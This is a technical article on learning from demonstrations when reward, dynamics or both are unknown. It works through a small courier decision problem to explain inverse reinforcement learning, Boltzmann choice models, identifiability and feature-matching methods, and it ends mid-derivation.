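# Learning from demonstrations when the reward, the dynamics or both are unknown

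## Decision problems, demonstrations and a worked example

In learning from demonstrations, a machine learning system (the learner) picks up a behaviour, or the purpose behind it, by watching another agent (the demonstrator) act. The field is also called imitation learning or apprenticeship learning, and economists who estimate people's preferences from their choices over time work on a closely related problem. Demonstrations are useful for tasks that people do easily but would struggle to specify as a formula for success. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples.

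What people do depends on what they want and what their actions bring about. A learner may not know the first (the reward), the second (the dynamics), or both, and the methods it can use depend on what it doesn't know. Stating this precisely requires a model of decision-making, and most of this literature uses the same one.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes an agent that makes one choice after another in a world that responds partly by chance. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s. It has these parts:

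- S, the set of states the world can be in, with s for a single state;
- A, the set of actions, with a for a single action;
- P(s′ | s, a), the dynamics: the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- R(s, a, s′), the reward: a number that scores that step;
- γ, the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later, or a horizon, which is the number of steps before everything stops (some problems have both).

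The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Whether this holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, observe that position, orientation and velocity may be enough for a car navigating a city, whereas a model of a racing car also needs the engine, tyres and suspension.

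A very small MDP is enough for most purposes here. A courier stands at a depot with a parcel and can cross a bridge or take the road. Delivery earns a reward of D = 10 and failure earns 0. The road always gets the parcel there, but the delay carries a penalty of c = 2. The bridge has no such penalty and succeeds with probability p = 0.9; otherwise it is shut and the delivery fails. There are three states (depot, delivered, failed), two actions, and one decision, so discounting has no effect.

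| Action at the depot | Next state | Probability (dynamics) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Delivered | 0.9 | 10 |
| Bridge | Failed | 0.1 | 0 |
| Road | Delivered | 1 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

The reward column gives a score for each outcome. Many authors instead write the reward as R(s, a), a score for taking an action in a state. This shorthand does no harm when everything about the problem is known. Here, though, it would make the bridge's entry 0.9 × 10 = 9, which mixes a fact about the bridge into what should describe only what the courier cares about.

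### Policies, values and the Bellman equation

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value, V^π(s), is the total reward the agent can expect when it starts in s and follows π from there, with later rewards discounted:

V^π(s) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and E is the average over everything chance might do. The Q-function splits this up by action: Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking a now and continuing according to the policy afterwards. For an agent that always does the best it can, the two functions fit together in the Bellman equation:

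Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a)

The first line averages over the possible next states, adding the reward for each transition to the discounted value of the next state. The second picks the best action. V appears on both sides of the equation, but it can be found by starting from any guess, computing the right-hand side, using the result as the new guess, and repeating. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review the standard argument for why this works. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ, so when γ is below 1 the guesses converge on the only solution. Convergence is slow when γ is close to 1, and each round takes a lot of computation when there are many states, because it has to consider every action and every pair of states.

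One pass is enough for the courier. The bridge has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and the road has a value of 8, so a courier who maximises expected value takes the bridge on every trip.

That calculation is an instance of the forward problem, which is to work out the behaviour from the reward and the dynamics. Planning and reinforcement learning both address this problem. A planning agent knows P, but a reinforcement learning agent may not. In that case, a method such as Q-learning adjusts its estimate of each Q(s, a) slightly after every trial, using the next state it observes. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, inferring a reward from behaviour.

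### Noisy choice and the soft Bellman equation

People make different choices in the same situation, and even the same person chooses differently on different days. A model of strict maximisation cannot account for this variation. If the model predicts that the courier always takes the bridge, one logged trip by road has probability zero and refutes the model outright. Rawat and Rust describe this as the first obstacle that statistical work on such data must overcome.

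The usual way round is the Boltzmann policy, in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The denominator sums over all available actions a′ so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets how strongly the agent responds to differences in value. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it approaches the strict maximiser. The courier example uses β = 1 from here on, so the probability of taking the road is e⁸ / (e⁹ + e⁸) = 1 / (1 + e), or about 27%.

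An agent that chooses this way now will presumably choose this way later too, and the value of future states ought to reflect that. The soft Bellman equation keeps the line for Q and replaces the maximum in the line for V:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s, a))

The right-hand side is a "soft maximum". *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) states that, at β = 1, the soft maximum of n numbers is at least the largest of them and at most the largest plus log n. For the courier it is 9.31, compared with a hard maximum of 9. Under the policy, the probability of action a in state s can then be written compactly as exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]), the form used in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024). For the road, this is exp(8 − 9.31), again 27%.

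The courier's value of 9.31 is higher than that of the better route, even though the courier sometimes takes the worse one, because it includes entropy as well as reward. The average reward of someone who takes the road 27% of the time is 8.73. The other 0.58 is the entropy of the choice, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy is zero when the agent always does the same thing and largest when every action is equally likely. Maximising expected reward plus 1/β times entropy at every step gives exactly the Boltzmann policy and the soft Bellman equation.

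With a single decision the bonus changes nothing, because neither route leads to another choice, but it does matter one step earlier. Suppose the courier must first accept or decline the job, and declining is worth 9.2. A strict maximiser declines, because accepting is worth only 9. A courier who follows the soft equation values the job at 9.31 and accepts 53% of the time. If the courier chose just as noisily but counted the later road trips only as losses, the job would be worth 8.73 and the acceptance rate would fall to 38%. A model of a noisy demonstrator must therefore also include how the demonstrator values noise in its later choices.

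Researchers disagree about what the entropy bonus represents. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust describe it, the courier always maximises, but knows things the observer does not, such as roadworks or a sore knee, that change the worth of each route from day to day. If these changes follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the choices look Boltzmann to the observer, and the entropy term equals the average benefit of the hidden information. The machine-learning version adds a preference for randomising to the objective, which Gleave and Toyer treat as a way to model mistakes. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies, and their explanation seems more natural for a human courier. Both versions predict the same choices, but they differ on the courier's welfare. The courier enjoys 9.31 on average if the entropy term reflects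 hidden information, but only 8.73 if it models mistakes.

The bonus should also be limited to the randomness in the courier's own choice, excluding whether the bridge fails. Gleave and Toyer show that rewarding the randomness of the whole trajectory, including outcomes, biases an agent towards actions with uncertain results. For the courier, this would add about 0.33 to the bridge only because it sometimes fails, and cut the road's share from 27% to 21%.

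*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential form from axioms, chiefly the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Applied to choice, this axiom requires that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depend only on the difference in their values, whatever other actions are available. With three or more actions, this and a requirement that better actions be more likely force the exponential form. A companion axiom about the value of a set of available actions then yields the entropy bonus. With only two actions, the exponential is not forced, because any increasing function of the difference satisfies the requirement. The courier has only two actions, so the figure of 27% rests on a convention, though the direction of every effect below does not.

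Pitis also warns that the axiom is a poor fit for actions that closely resemble each other. If we list the bridge's two lanes as separate actions, each worth 9, the road's share drops to 16%, although the journey is the same.

### What a demonstration contains

A demonstration is a record of the demonstrator's states and actions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it as a set of state-action pairs (s, a), or sometimes triples (s, a, s′) that include the next state. They call records of states alone "observations". Gammelli and colleagues also allow whole trajectories, each with a note of the context in which the expert performed it. None of these formats includes the reward. The learner sees that the courier took the bridge, and perhaps that the parcel arrived, but not the reward of 10.

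Gleave and Toyer write the probability of a trajectory as a product, in which the first factor, I(s₀), is the probability of the starting state:

I(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The agent chooses an action according to its policy, and the dynamics then determine the result. Over a thousand trips, the courier would on average make 658 deliveries by bridge, fail 73 times at the bridge and make 269 deliveries by road. A log of state-action pairs would show 731 bridge trips and 269 road trips, but not the failures. A log of states alone would show 927 deliveries and 73 failures, but not which route each successful trip took.

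All this assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the job, as the courier is, with no audience in mind. Someone who knows that a learner is watching may act differently in order to teach, and *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models such demonstrations as messages about the reward.

### How reward and dynamics combine in the courier's choice

The Boltzmann probability depends only on the difference between the two routes' values. The road is worth D − c and the bridge pD, so the road's advantage is

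(D − c) − pD = (1 − p)D − c

and the courier takes the road with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β[(1 − p)D − c])). The term (1 − p)D is what the courier expects to lose to a shut bridge, and c is the price of avoiding that loss. With the original numbers the advantage is 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1.

D and c belong to the reward, p to the dynamics. Changing any one of them can move the courier from a mild preference for the bridge to an equally mild preference for the road:

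| Change | D | c | p | Bridge worth | Road worth | Road's advantage | Share of trips by road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 0.9 | 9 | 8 | −1 | 27% |
| Less reliable bridge | 10 | 2 | 0.7 | 7 | 8 | +1 | 73% |
| More valuable parcel | 30 | 2 | 0.9 | 27 | 28 | +1 | 73% |
| Delay no longer matters | 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 | +1 | 73% |

The last three couriers behave identically at the depot, although one has a worse bridge, another has a costlier parcel, and the third is in no hurry.

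The equivalence also holds when behaviour does not change. With c fixed at 2, every combination of p and D for which (1 − p)D equals 1 gives the original courier's 27%. Two examples are a parcel worth 5 with a bridge that works 80% of the time, and a parcel worth 20 with a bridge that works 95% of the time. The choice depends on the product because expected value multiplies the amount at stake by its probability. The sharpness β multiplies the whole advantage, so doubling β to 2 and halving every reward leaves the courier's behaviour unchanged. Fixing β at 1 therefore amounts to choosing the unit of reward.

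Demonstrations would be even less informative if the courier strictly maximised. With D = 10 and c = 2, the maximising courier takes the bridge whenever p is above 0.8, so it behaves the same whether the bridge is open 81% of the time or always. The Boltzmann courier's choice probabilities change at least slightly with every change in p.

The p in the formula is the courier's estimate of how often the bridge works, which determines the route the courier chooses. The number of parcels that arrive also depends on how often the bridge actually works. The figures above assume that the two probabilities are equal. A courier who wrongly believed that the bridge worked only 70% of the time would take the road on 73% of trips, like the courier in the table whose bridge really is that unreliable, and would keep doing so even though nine in ten of their bridge trips succeeded.

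## The four settings: which of reward and dynamics is known

Suppose a learner sees the courier take the road on 27% of trips. It may already know how often the bridge is open (the dynamics), what a delivery is worth to the courier (the reward), or neither. In the usual notation, M is a complete MDP and a backslash means "without", so M\R lacks the reward, M\P lacks the dynamics and M\{R,P} lacks both. In every setting, the learner knows the states, the actions and the discount factor.

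| Setting | What the learner has | What it can try to produce | Families of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both known (M) | R and P | The best policy and its value | Planning: value iteration, policy iteration, tree search |
| Reward unknown (M\R) | P and demonstrations | A policy; a reward, or the set of rewards that fit | Inverse reinforcement learning; structural estimation in economics |
| Dynamics unknown (M\P) | R, with demonstrations, trials or both | A policy; an estimate of P; the demonstrator's beliefs about P | Reinforcement learning; fitting a model to logged transitions; inferring beliefs from choices |
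| Both unknown (M\{R,P}) | Demonstrations, sometimes with trials | A policy; R and P together | Behavioural cloning; adversarial imitation; joint estimation |

Planning methods such as value iteration and policy iteration need no demonstrator. Value iteration repeats the Bellman update described earlier, and policy iteration alternates between computing the value of the current policy and switching to any action that looks better. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. Adversarial imitation trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, and rewards the learner for pairs that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. Joint estimation fits a reward and a model of the dynamics to the same demonstrations.

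A method that needs little information also works when more is available. Behavioural cloning, for example, uses neither R nor P, so it can be used wherever the demonstrations include actions. A method built for M\R, however, needs some substitute for P before it can work in M\{R,P}.

### Where the problem came from

Control theorists worked on M\R long before it had that name. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Kalaba and Bellman (1963) started from a system's constraints and an optimal policy, and looked for a criterion function that would lead to that policy. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman took a narrower case, linear systems with quadratic costs, and asked for every quadratic cost under which a given control rule is optimal. Both papers allowed for more than one answer. Rawat and Rust trace inverse optimal control to Kalman's paper, although Kalaba and Bellman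 posed the problem a year earlier.

Economists reached this problem through a study of bus engine replacement. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) examined how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace each engine. Rust modelled Zurcher's decisions as the solution to a dynamic problem and estimated that problem's parameters with a "nested fixed point" algorithm. An outer search proposes parameter values, and an inner loop solves the Bellman equation for each proposal to compute the behaviour it implies. Economists call this structural estimation because it estimates the preferences and beliefs behind the choices rather than only summarising the choices.

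In computer science, the starting point was a three-page abstract by Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) credit it with introducing inverse reinforcement learning and suggesting models of human and animal behaviour as an application. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal and derived three algorithms, two of which need the demonstrator's entire policy. The notation MDP\R, for an MDP without a reward function, comes from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004).

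### Degrees of not knowing the dynamics

Papers that describe the problem as an MDP without its reward differ on whether the learner knows the transition probabilities, P. Arora and Doshi define inverse reinforcement learning for a learner that knows all of P. In *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treat P as unknown in imitation learning and assume only that the learner can act in the environment and record what happens. A third kind of learner can't act in the environment and has only a log of what somebody else did.

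An explicit model of P is the most useful thing to have. With it, the learner can compute the Bellman sum for any action in any state, including actions nobody has tried, and can re-solve the MDP for each reward it considers. Classic maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a reward by matching the demonstrator's average behaviour, depends on this. Rawat and Rust note that it also needs a state space small enough to list.

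A simulator supplies next states one at a time. The learner can send a simulated courier over the bridge and see whether the parcel arrives, and after 100 attempts its estimate of p will typically be off by about 0.03. Simulator access is enough for reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation. It also suits guided cost learning, described by Arora and Doshi, which runs the current controller, fits simple local dynamics to the results, improves the controller and repeats. Ng and Russell proposed estimating the value of policies from repeated trials when no model is available. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) calls their algorithm not very practical but an important first step.

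The robot could train on real streets instead of in a simulator, but about ten of those 100 attempts would lose a parcel. Rawat and Rust point out that most recent successes of reinforcement learning have come from training in simulation, where early mistakes do no harm. The algorithm may be "model-free", meaning that it never uses P directly, but somebody had to build P or a good approximation into the simulator. The term describes the algorithm, and readers can infer little from it about what people know. Confusingly, economists often call methods that use historical data "model-based", because one could estimate P from the data.

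With logged data only, the learner cannot try actions that the demonstrator did not take. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, observe that experts mostly show desired behaviour in desired states, which often leaves too little data to estimate P elsewhere. Methods for this setting have to fill the gaps with assumptions. MWAL, one of the methods that Arora and Doshi review, counts outcomes for the state-action pairs that appear often enough and assumes that all others lead to a state with no exit. Another method breaks a robot's movement into parts, such as each wheel turning at the intended speed, so that data from one manoeuvre can help predict others that use the same wheels. Arora and Doshi judge that the shared parts generalise better than the counts, which seems right as long as the parts behave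 the same way everywhere.

Logs also cause a subtler problem in a large state space, where each state-action pair may appear only once, with one next state. A learner can test a candidate Q-function by comparing Q(s, a) with what followed. But the correct value of the bridge is 9 and individual trips come out at 10 or 0, so even the correct Q-function has an average squared error of 9. Rawat and Rust show that this extra error changes with the candidate. Choosing the candidate with the smallest total error therefore favours Q-functions that give all possible next states similar values, and generally selects a wrong one. A learner with a written model avoids this by averaging over next states before squaring. Without a model, it can estimate that average with a separate function, or hold the next states' values fixed while it fits Q and then update them.

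If the log contains only isolated state-action pairs, with no next states at all, behavioural cloning still works on it and little else does.

### What the demonstrator believes about the world

A demonstrator such as the courier can be wrong about the world, so Herman and colleagues list three unknowns: the reward R, the real dynamics P and the demonstrator's subjective dynamics P_A.

In the log, the courier who underestimates the bridge's success rate at 70% takes the road on 73% of trips, and 90% of the bridge trips succeed. A learner that knows a delivery is worth 10, and assumes the courier knows the bridge's true success rate, must explain the courier's caution through the reward. The only delay penalty that fits is c = 0, so the learner concludes that the courier doesn't mind the delay, when the true penalty is still c = 2.

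Economists call the assumption that P_A equals P "rational expectations". Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption, but it is also very convenient. With enough logged transitions, the analyst can estimate P and treat the estimate as the demonstrator's belief, which turns M\{R,P} into M\R. This seems safer for someone like Zurcher, who ran a garage and saw engines fail, than for a driver new to the city. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) makes a weaker assumption, that the agent understands the basic structure of its task but may have its own values for the parameters, which the method infers. Its test case used simulated agents in a task from neuroscience, catching fireflies in virtual reality.

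The M\P row of the table thus covers two questions, how the world works and how the demonstrator thinks it works. A learner needs to answer the first to deliver parcels and the second to predict what the courier will do.

### Copying, transfer and knowing the reward

An error that makes a learner useless for one purpose may be harmless for another. Suppose a learner knows that p is 0.9, sees the road chosen on 27% of trips, and estimates that the parcel is worth 30 and the delay penalty is 4. The true values are 10 and 2, but both pairs give the road an advantage of −1, so the data can't distinguish them.

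If the aim is to copy the courier at this depot, the learner has succeeded, because it takes the road as often as the courier does and delivers as many parcels. Similarly, Abbeel and Ng showed that their learner performs close to the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

If the aim is transfer, the error shows as soon as the dynamics change. Suppose the bridge deteriorates until it works 70% of the time. The courier now takes the road on 73% of trips, but the learner, which has inferred much higher stakes, takes it on 99%. An inferred reward can therefore fit the demonstrations perfectly and still lead to the wrong choices in the next environment. Arora and Doshi repeat Russell's argument that rewards transfer better than policies, because a small change in the environment can make a policy useless while the reward stays the same.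 That argument assumes the reward is the true one.

If the aim is to learn the reward itself, for example because the courier's employer wants to compensate for delays, the estimate is wrong by a factor of two even if the bridge never changes.

Missing dynamics have different effects. Behavioural cloning can copy without P, though Burnwal and colleagues warn that one mistaken action may lead the learner into states the demonstrations never covered, where it has no examples to copy. Transfer requires the *new* dynamics or trials in the new environment; the learner needs the old P only to infer a reward from the old behaviour. When the goal is to recover the reward itself, a wrong P directly causes errors, as in the earlier example of the courier with the wrong belief about the bridge.

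Rawat and Rust describe economists as mainly interested in what people would do under a new policy, and machine learning researchers as mainly interested in training agents from expert demonstrations. Their example from economics is Denmark, which had taxed new cars heavily for so long that past behaviour gave little clue to the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences and computed how they would respond to other tax rates. Their model predicted that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Copying Danish drivers could not have produced this prediction, because the policy had never existed. Ng and Russell had both interests from the start. They mention acquiring skilled behaviour and finding out what reward a natural system optimises.

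### Counting the unknowns

Counting free parameters shows how little behaviour reveals about the reward and dynamics. In an MDP with 10 states and 4 actions, a policy has four probabilities in each state. They add up to one, so three are free, which makes 30 numbers in total. A reward on state-action pairs has 40 numbers, and a reward on transitions, like the courier's, has 400. The dynamics have ten next-state probabilities for each of the 40 state-action pairs, nine of them free, which makes 360.

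So even a learner that knew the demonstrator's policy perfectly would have to work out 400 unknowns from 30 numbers, and many combinations of reward and dynamics must produce the same policy. If the learner also knows the dynamics P, 40 unknowns remain, which is ten more than the 30 numbers in the policy, or one extra for each state. If it knows the reward R instead, 360 remain. Rawat and Rust include the discount factor, fewer rewards and more transition probabilities, and count 431 unknowns for an MDP of this size, which doesn't change the conclusion.

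These figures assume a demonstrator whose choices are somewhat noisy. A strict maximiser reveals only which action it prefers in each state. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible policies, so the whole policy contains 20 bits of information.

Each logged next state is direct evidence about the dynamics, P, for the action taken. A Boltzmann demonstrator eventually tries every action in every state it reaches, so if it reaches every state, its demonstrations could in time reveal all 360 numbers. A strict maximiser tries only one action per state, so its demonstrations reveal at most 90. Demonstrations don't record the reward, so they give no similar direct evidence about it, a difference between the two gaps that the table doesn't show.

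In practice, researchers reduce the number of unknowns by making assumptions. They might write the reward as a weighted sum of five known features, which leaves only the five weights to find. The courier's problem has only three unknowns, D, c and p, because the model leaves out everything else. A single choice probability is enough to find only one of them, and only if the other two are already known.

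### Cases that don't fit neatly

In chess the reward is known to be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The rules determine where each piece lands, but the next position a player faces also depends on the opponent's reply, so P is only partly known. Rawat and Rust call chess an intermediate case. Q-learning through self-play is model-free because it never computes P and instead lets a copy of the program reply. AlphaZero, a chess and Go program, counts as model-based because it uses the rules to search ahead. Chess seems to belong in M\P, though access to the dynamics varies. The board can be simulated perfectly and a strong opponent adequately, but for a particular human rival only records of past games are available.

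Video raises a different problem because it shows states without actions. The actions are missing from the data regardless of what is known about the reward and dynamics, so the problem can occur in any setting that uses demonstrations. Burnwal and colleagues call it learning from observation. One approach is to use an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action from two successive states. The learner can train this model on its own trials, then use it to label the video with actions.

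The labels can be wrong because the most probable action given two states depends on the policy as well as the dynamics. Suppose the learner tries the two routes equally often. Then 47% of its successful deliveries will have gone by bridge, compared with 71% of the courier's, because the courier favours the bridge. If the learner applies its own 47% to the courier's successful deliveries, and correctly assigns every failure to the bridge, it will estimate that the courier takes the bridge on 51% of trips instead of the true 73%. A learner that knows P can do better with the same video. If the bridge fails one time in ten, 73 failures in a thousand trips imply about 730 bridge trips.

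One advantage of leaving actions out is that the demonstrator doesn't need the same body as the learner. A slow robot can't repeat the movements of a fast one, but it may be able to pass through the same places. Burnwal and colleagues distinguish demonstrators that share the learner's dynamics, those with different dynamics and those with a different body. A flat battery, a slippery floor or a heavier load is enough to change the dynamics. When only the dynamics differ, some methods train the learner to visit each state as often as the demonstrator does, without matching the exact sequence. P then has two real versions, the demonstrator's and the learner's, and both are separate from what the demonstrator believes P to be. Sometimes only part of an action is missing. Arora and Doshi give the example of a robot that watches a person pick fruit but can't see how hard the person squeezes.

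The table does not cover an unknown discount factor. Suppose the road carries no penalty but takes one step longer, and the courier discounts at γ = 0.8. The road is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, just as it was with the penalty, and the courier takes it on 27% of trips. A learner that assumes no discounting will infer a penalty of 2 and fit the data perfectly. If a parcel worth 30 then arrives, the learner predicts that the courier will take the road on 73% of trips. But the discounting courier values the road at 24 and the bridge at 27, and takes the road on only 5%. The discount factor can reasonably be grouped with the reward, as part of what the demonstrator wants. Economists usually fix it in advance. Rawat and Rust cite results showing that it can be inferred from the data under rational expectations and certain restrictions on the reward, or when the learner observes experts with different planning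 horizons.

Dong and Wang (2024), in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also allow the state space and the action space to be unknown. Their example is a grid with one blocked square somewhere in a known set of squares, which the learner must locate from an agent's behaviour. The method searches for the optimal policy closest to the observed one, together with whatever missing components would make it optimal, so the observed behaviour may contain mistakes. The problem still fits the table as a form of M\P, with a short list of candidates in place of 360 free numbers, because the learner handles an unknown action or state by picking one set of transition probabilities from that list.

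The problem is much worse when the learner has no list, because it doesn't know that anything is missing. Suppose a courier strictly maximises reward and hears on the radio each morning whether the bridge is open. The bridge is shut one day in ten, and the courier takes the road on those days and never loses a parcel. To a learner whose states leave out the radio, the road trips look like noise and the bridge trips always succeed. If the learner estimates P from the log, it will conclude that the bridge never fails, take it every day and lose 10% of parcels. If it clones the policy, it will take the road on a random 10% of days and lose 9% of parcels.

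## Reward unknown, dynamics known: inferring a reward from behaviour

A learner that knows the dynamics can plan, so for any candidate reward it can work out how someone who wanted that reward would act and compare that with what the demonstrator did. The methods for M\R all rely on this comparison, but they differ in what counts as a match and in how they choose among the many rewards that match.

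### A test for optimal behaviour

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, start with a demonstrator who always acts optimally, a reward that depends only on the state, and a learner that knows the demonstrator's entire policy. To keep the notation short, let a₁ stand for whatever action the demonstrator takes in each state. R is the list of state rewards, V is the list of state values under the demonstrator's policy, and P₁ and Pₐ are the tables of next-state probabilities for a₁ and for some other action a. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever a₁ leads:

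V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. Rawat and Rust use the same formula for policy iteration and note that it has exactly one solution.

The policy is optimal if no other action would do better in any state, which means that R + γP₁V ≥ R + γPₐV. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, then cancels R, which is the same on both sides because the reward of the current state doesn't depend on the action. Substituting for V leaves Ng and Russell's condition:

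(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

The learner knows everything that multiplies R, so this is a list of linear inequalities in R, one for each state and alternative action. An MDP with 10 states and 4 actions has 30 inequalities. The policy is optimal under a reward exactly when the reward satisfies all of them.

A reward of zero in every state also satisfies them, because each inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 and every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. A reward of 5 in every state of an endless task satisfies them for the same reason. The condition can therefore exclude some rewards without identifying a unique one.

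Ng and Russell choose among the survivors with a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all linear. It maximises

Σₛ minₐ [(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the condition above and a cap on the size of each reward. The first sum measures how much the demonstrator would lose in each state by switching to the next best action. It is zero for the zero reward, so the programme prefers rewards that give the demonstrator a clear reason to act as it did. The second sum favours simple rewards with many zeros, and λ sets how strongly. Without the cap, the programme could improve any useful reward for ever by multiplying it.

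The inferred reward can be far from the true one. Suppose a courier always uses the bridge, and only the final states have rewards, which are truly 10 for delivered on time, 8 for delivered late and 0 for failed. The courier's margin for choosing the bridge is 0.9 times the first reward, plus 0.1 times the third, minus the second. With a cap of 10 and λ = 0.5, the programme sets the rewards to 10, −10 and 0 to make this margin large. Late delivery is now worse than failure, so a learner with this reward would take the bridge even if it never opened. The real courier would switch to the road once the bridge worked less than 80% of the time. The inferred rewards also depend on λ, which the courier's behaviour doesn't determine. Above λ = 1, the programme sets all three rewards to zero.

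### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng avoid this problem because they aim only to match the demonstrator's performance, not to recover the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). For a driver, φ(s) might record whether the car has just hit another one and which lane it is in. The learner knows the features but not the weights w. The value of a policy is then

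E[ Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) ] = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w · μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's expected feature counts, such as the discounted number of time steps it spends in the left lane. A policy's value is the dot product of the reward weights and these counts, so two policies with the same counts have the same value under any weights. The learner can estimate the demonstrator's counts, μ_E, by averaging over the recorded trajectories.

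To find a policy with similar counts, the learner alternates between guessing a reward and planning for it:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most a small number ε.
4. Otherwise, solve the MDP for those weights, add the resulting policy and its counts to the collection, and go back to step 2.

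Step 2 is the same problem as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. When the loop stops, some mixture of the collected policies has counts within ε of the demonstrator's. To use this mixture, the learner can pick one of the policies at random, with fixed probabilities, at the start of each trajectory.

The guarantee takes one line. If w* is the true weight vector and its length is at most 1, then

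|w* · μ(π) − w* · μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The difference in value can't exceed the length of the weight vector w* times the distance between the counts. This holds for every w* of that length, so the learner doesn't need to know which one is right.

The courier example shows how wrong the guessed reward can be even when the learner matches the courier's performance. Use two features, whether the parcel arrives and whether it is late. The courier, who takes the road on 27% of trips, has feature counts of 0.927 and 0.269. Always taking the bridge gives 0.9 and 0, and always taking the road gives 1 and 1. If the learner starts with the bridge policy, the weights that most favour the courier over it are proportional to the difference in counts, 0.027 and 0.269. The guessed reward therefore values lateness ten times as much as delivery. It is the only reward the learner considers, and the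 best policy for it is to take the road every time. No weights make the courier better than both policies, so the loop stops. A mixture of 73% bridge and 27% road matches the courier's counts exactly and earns the same 8.73 under the true reward.

The match holds only on average. If a trajectory covered a whole week of trips, this learner would use either the bridge all week or the road all week, which the courier never does. The match also covers only the listed features. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward includes something else, the extra loss is at most proportional to the size of the omitted part.

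Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop always ends and that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The bound is very conservative. With 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99, it requires about 100,000 trajectories to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a return at most 10 below the expert's, out of a possible 100. In their experiments on a 128 by 128 grid, with 64 features and known dynamics, a few trajectories brought the learner close to the expert's performance. Copying the expert's action in squares the expert had visited, and acting at random elsewhere, required far more.

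In a second experiment, one author drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions, while the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, a person picked the best policy from each collection, and the learner reproduced every style. The inferred weight on collisions was −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one. But the nasty driver's weights also favoured the right-hand lane, which wasn't part of the style, and the learner spent 58% of its time there, while the demonstrator spent 47%. It would therefore be unwise to read the weights as the driver's motives, and Abbeel and Ng make no guarantee about them.

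### Maximum entropy

Many policies can share the same feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng's loop returns whichever mixture it reaches. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds the least structure beyond what the counts require. Gleave and Toyer mention a justification from game theory. If an adversary can choose the true distribution from all those that match the feature counts, predicting with the highest-entropy one minimises the worst-case log loss.

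When actions have certain outcomes, this principle makes the probability of a trajectory τ depend exponentially on its reward:

P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w)

Here f(τ) is the trajectory's feature counts and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible trajectories. The weights started life as multipliers that enforce the match between the learner's counts and the demonstrator's, and they turn out to behave exactly like the weights of a reward. The learner fits them by maximum likelihood, choosing the w that makes the logged trajectories most probable. The average log-likelihood is w · f̄ − log Z(w), where f̄ is the average of the observed counts, and its gradient is

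f̄ − Σ_τ P(τ) f(τ)

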